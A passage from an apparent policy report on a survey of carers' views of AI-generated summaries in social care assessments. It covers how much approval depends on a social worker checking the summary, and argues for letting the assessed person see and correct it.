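
| The process... | Typed notes | Checked summary | Unchecked summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| saw Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Approval fell sharply when the summary wasn't checked. Carers rated a checked summary about as highly as typed notes for information and transparency, and the small differences could be due to chance. They still thought it was worse for privacy and for treating Alex as a person.

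The survey measured whether the process seemed fair, not whether the notes were accurate, and its sample came from an online panel. Carers read that the social worker reviewed the summary "to ensure it accurately reflected what was discussed", which is a more thorough check than many people get. A council that cites this survey as evidence of public support would need to provide that kind of review.

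Many carers who were open to the technology also wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and be able to correct it. The barristers ask for the same for asylum claimants. Alex was there for the whole conversation, remembers different parts of it than the social worker does, and has the strongest reason to read the summary carefully.

Some people can't check the summary without a translator or other help, and a young child may not dare to contradict it. In child protection, a parent may dispute something that is true, or learn from the summary who reported them. The agency would have to remove anything that could put someone at risk, and record any correction beside the original as the person's own claim.
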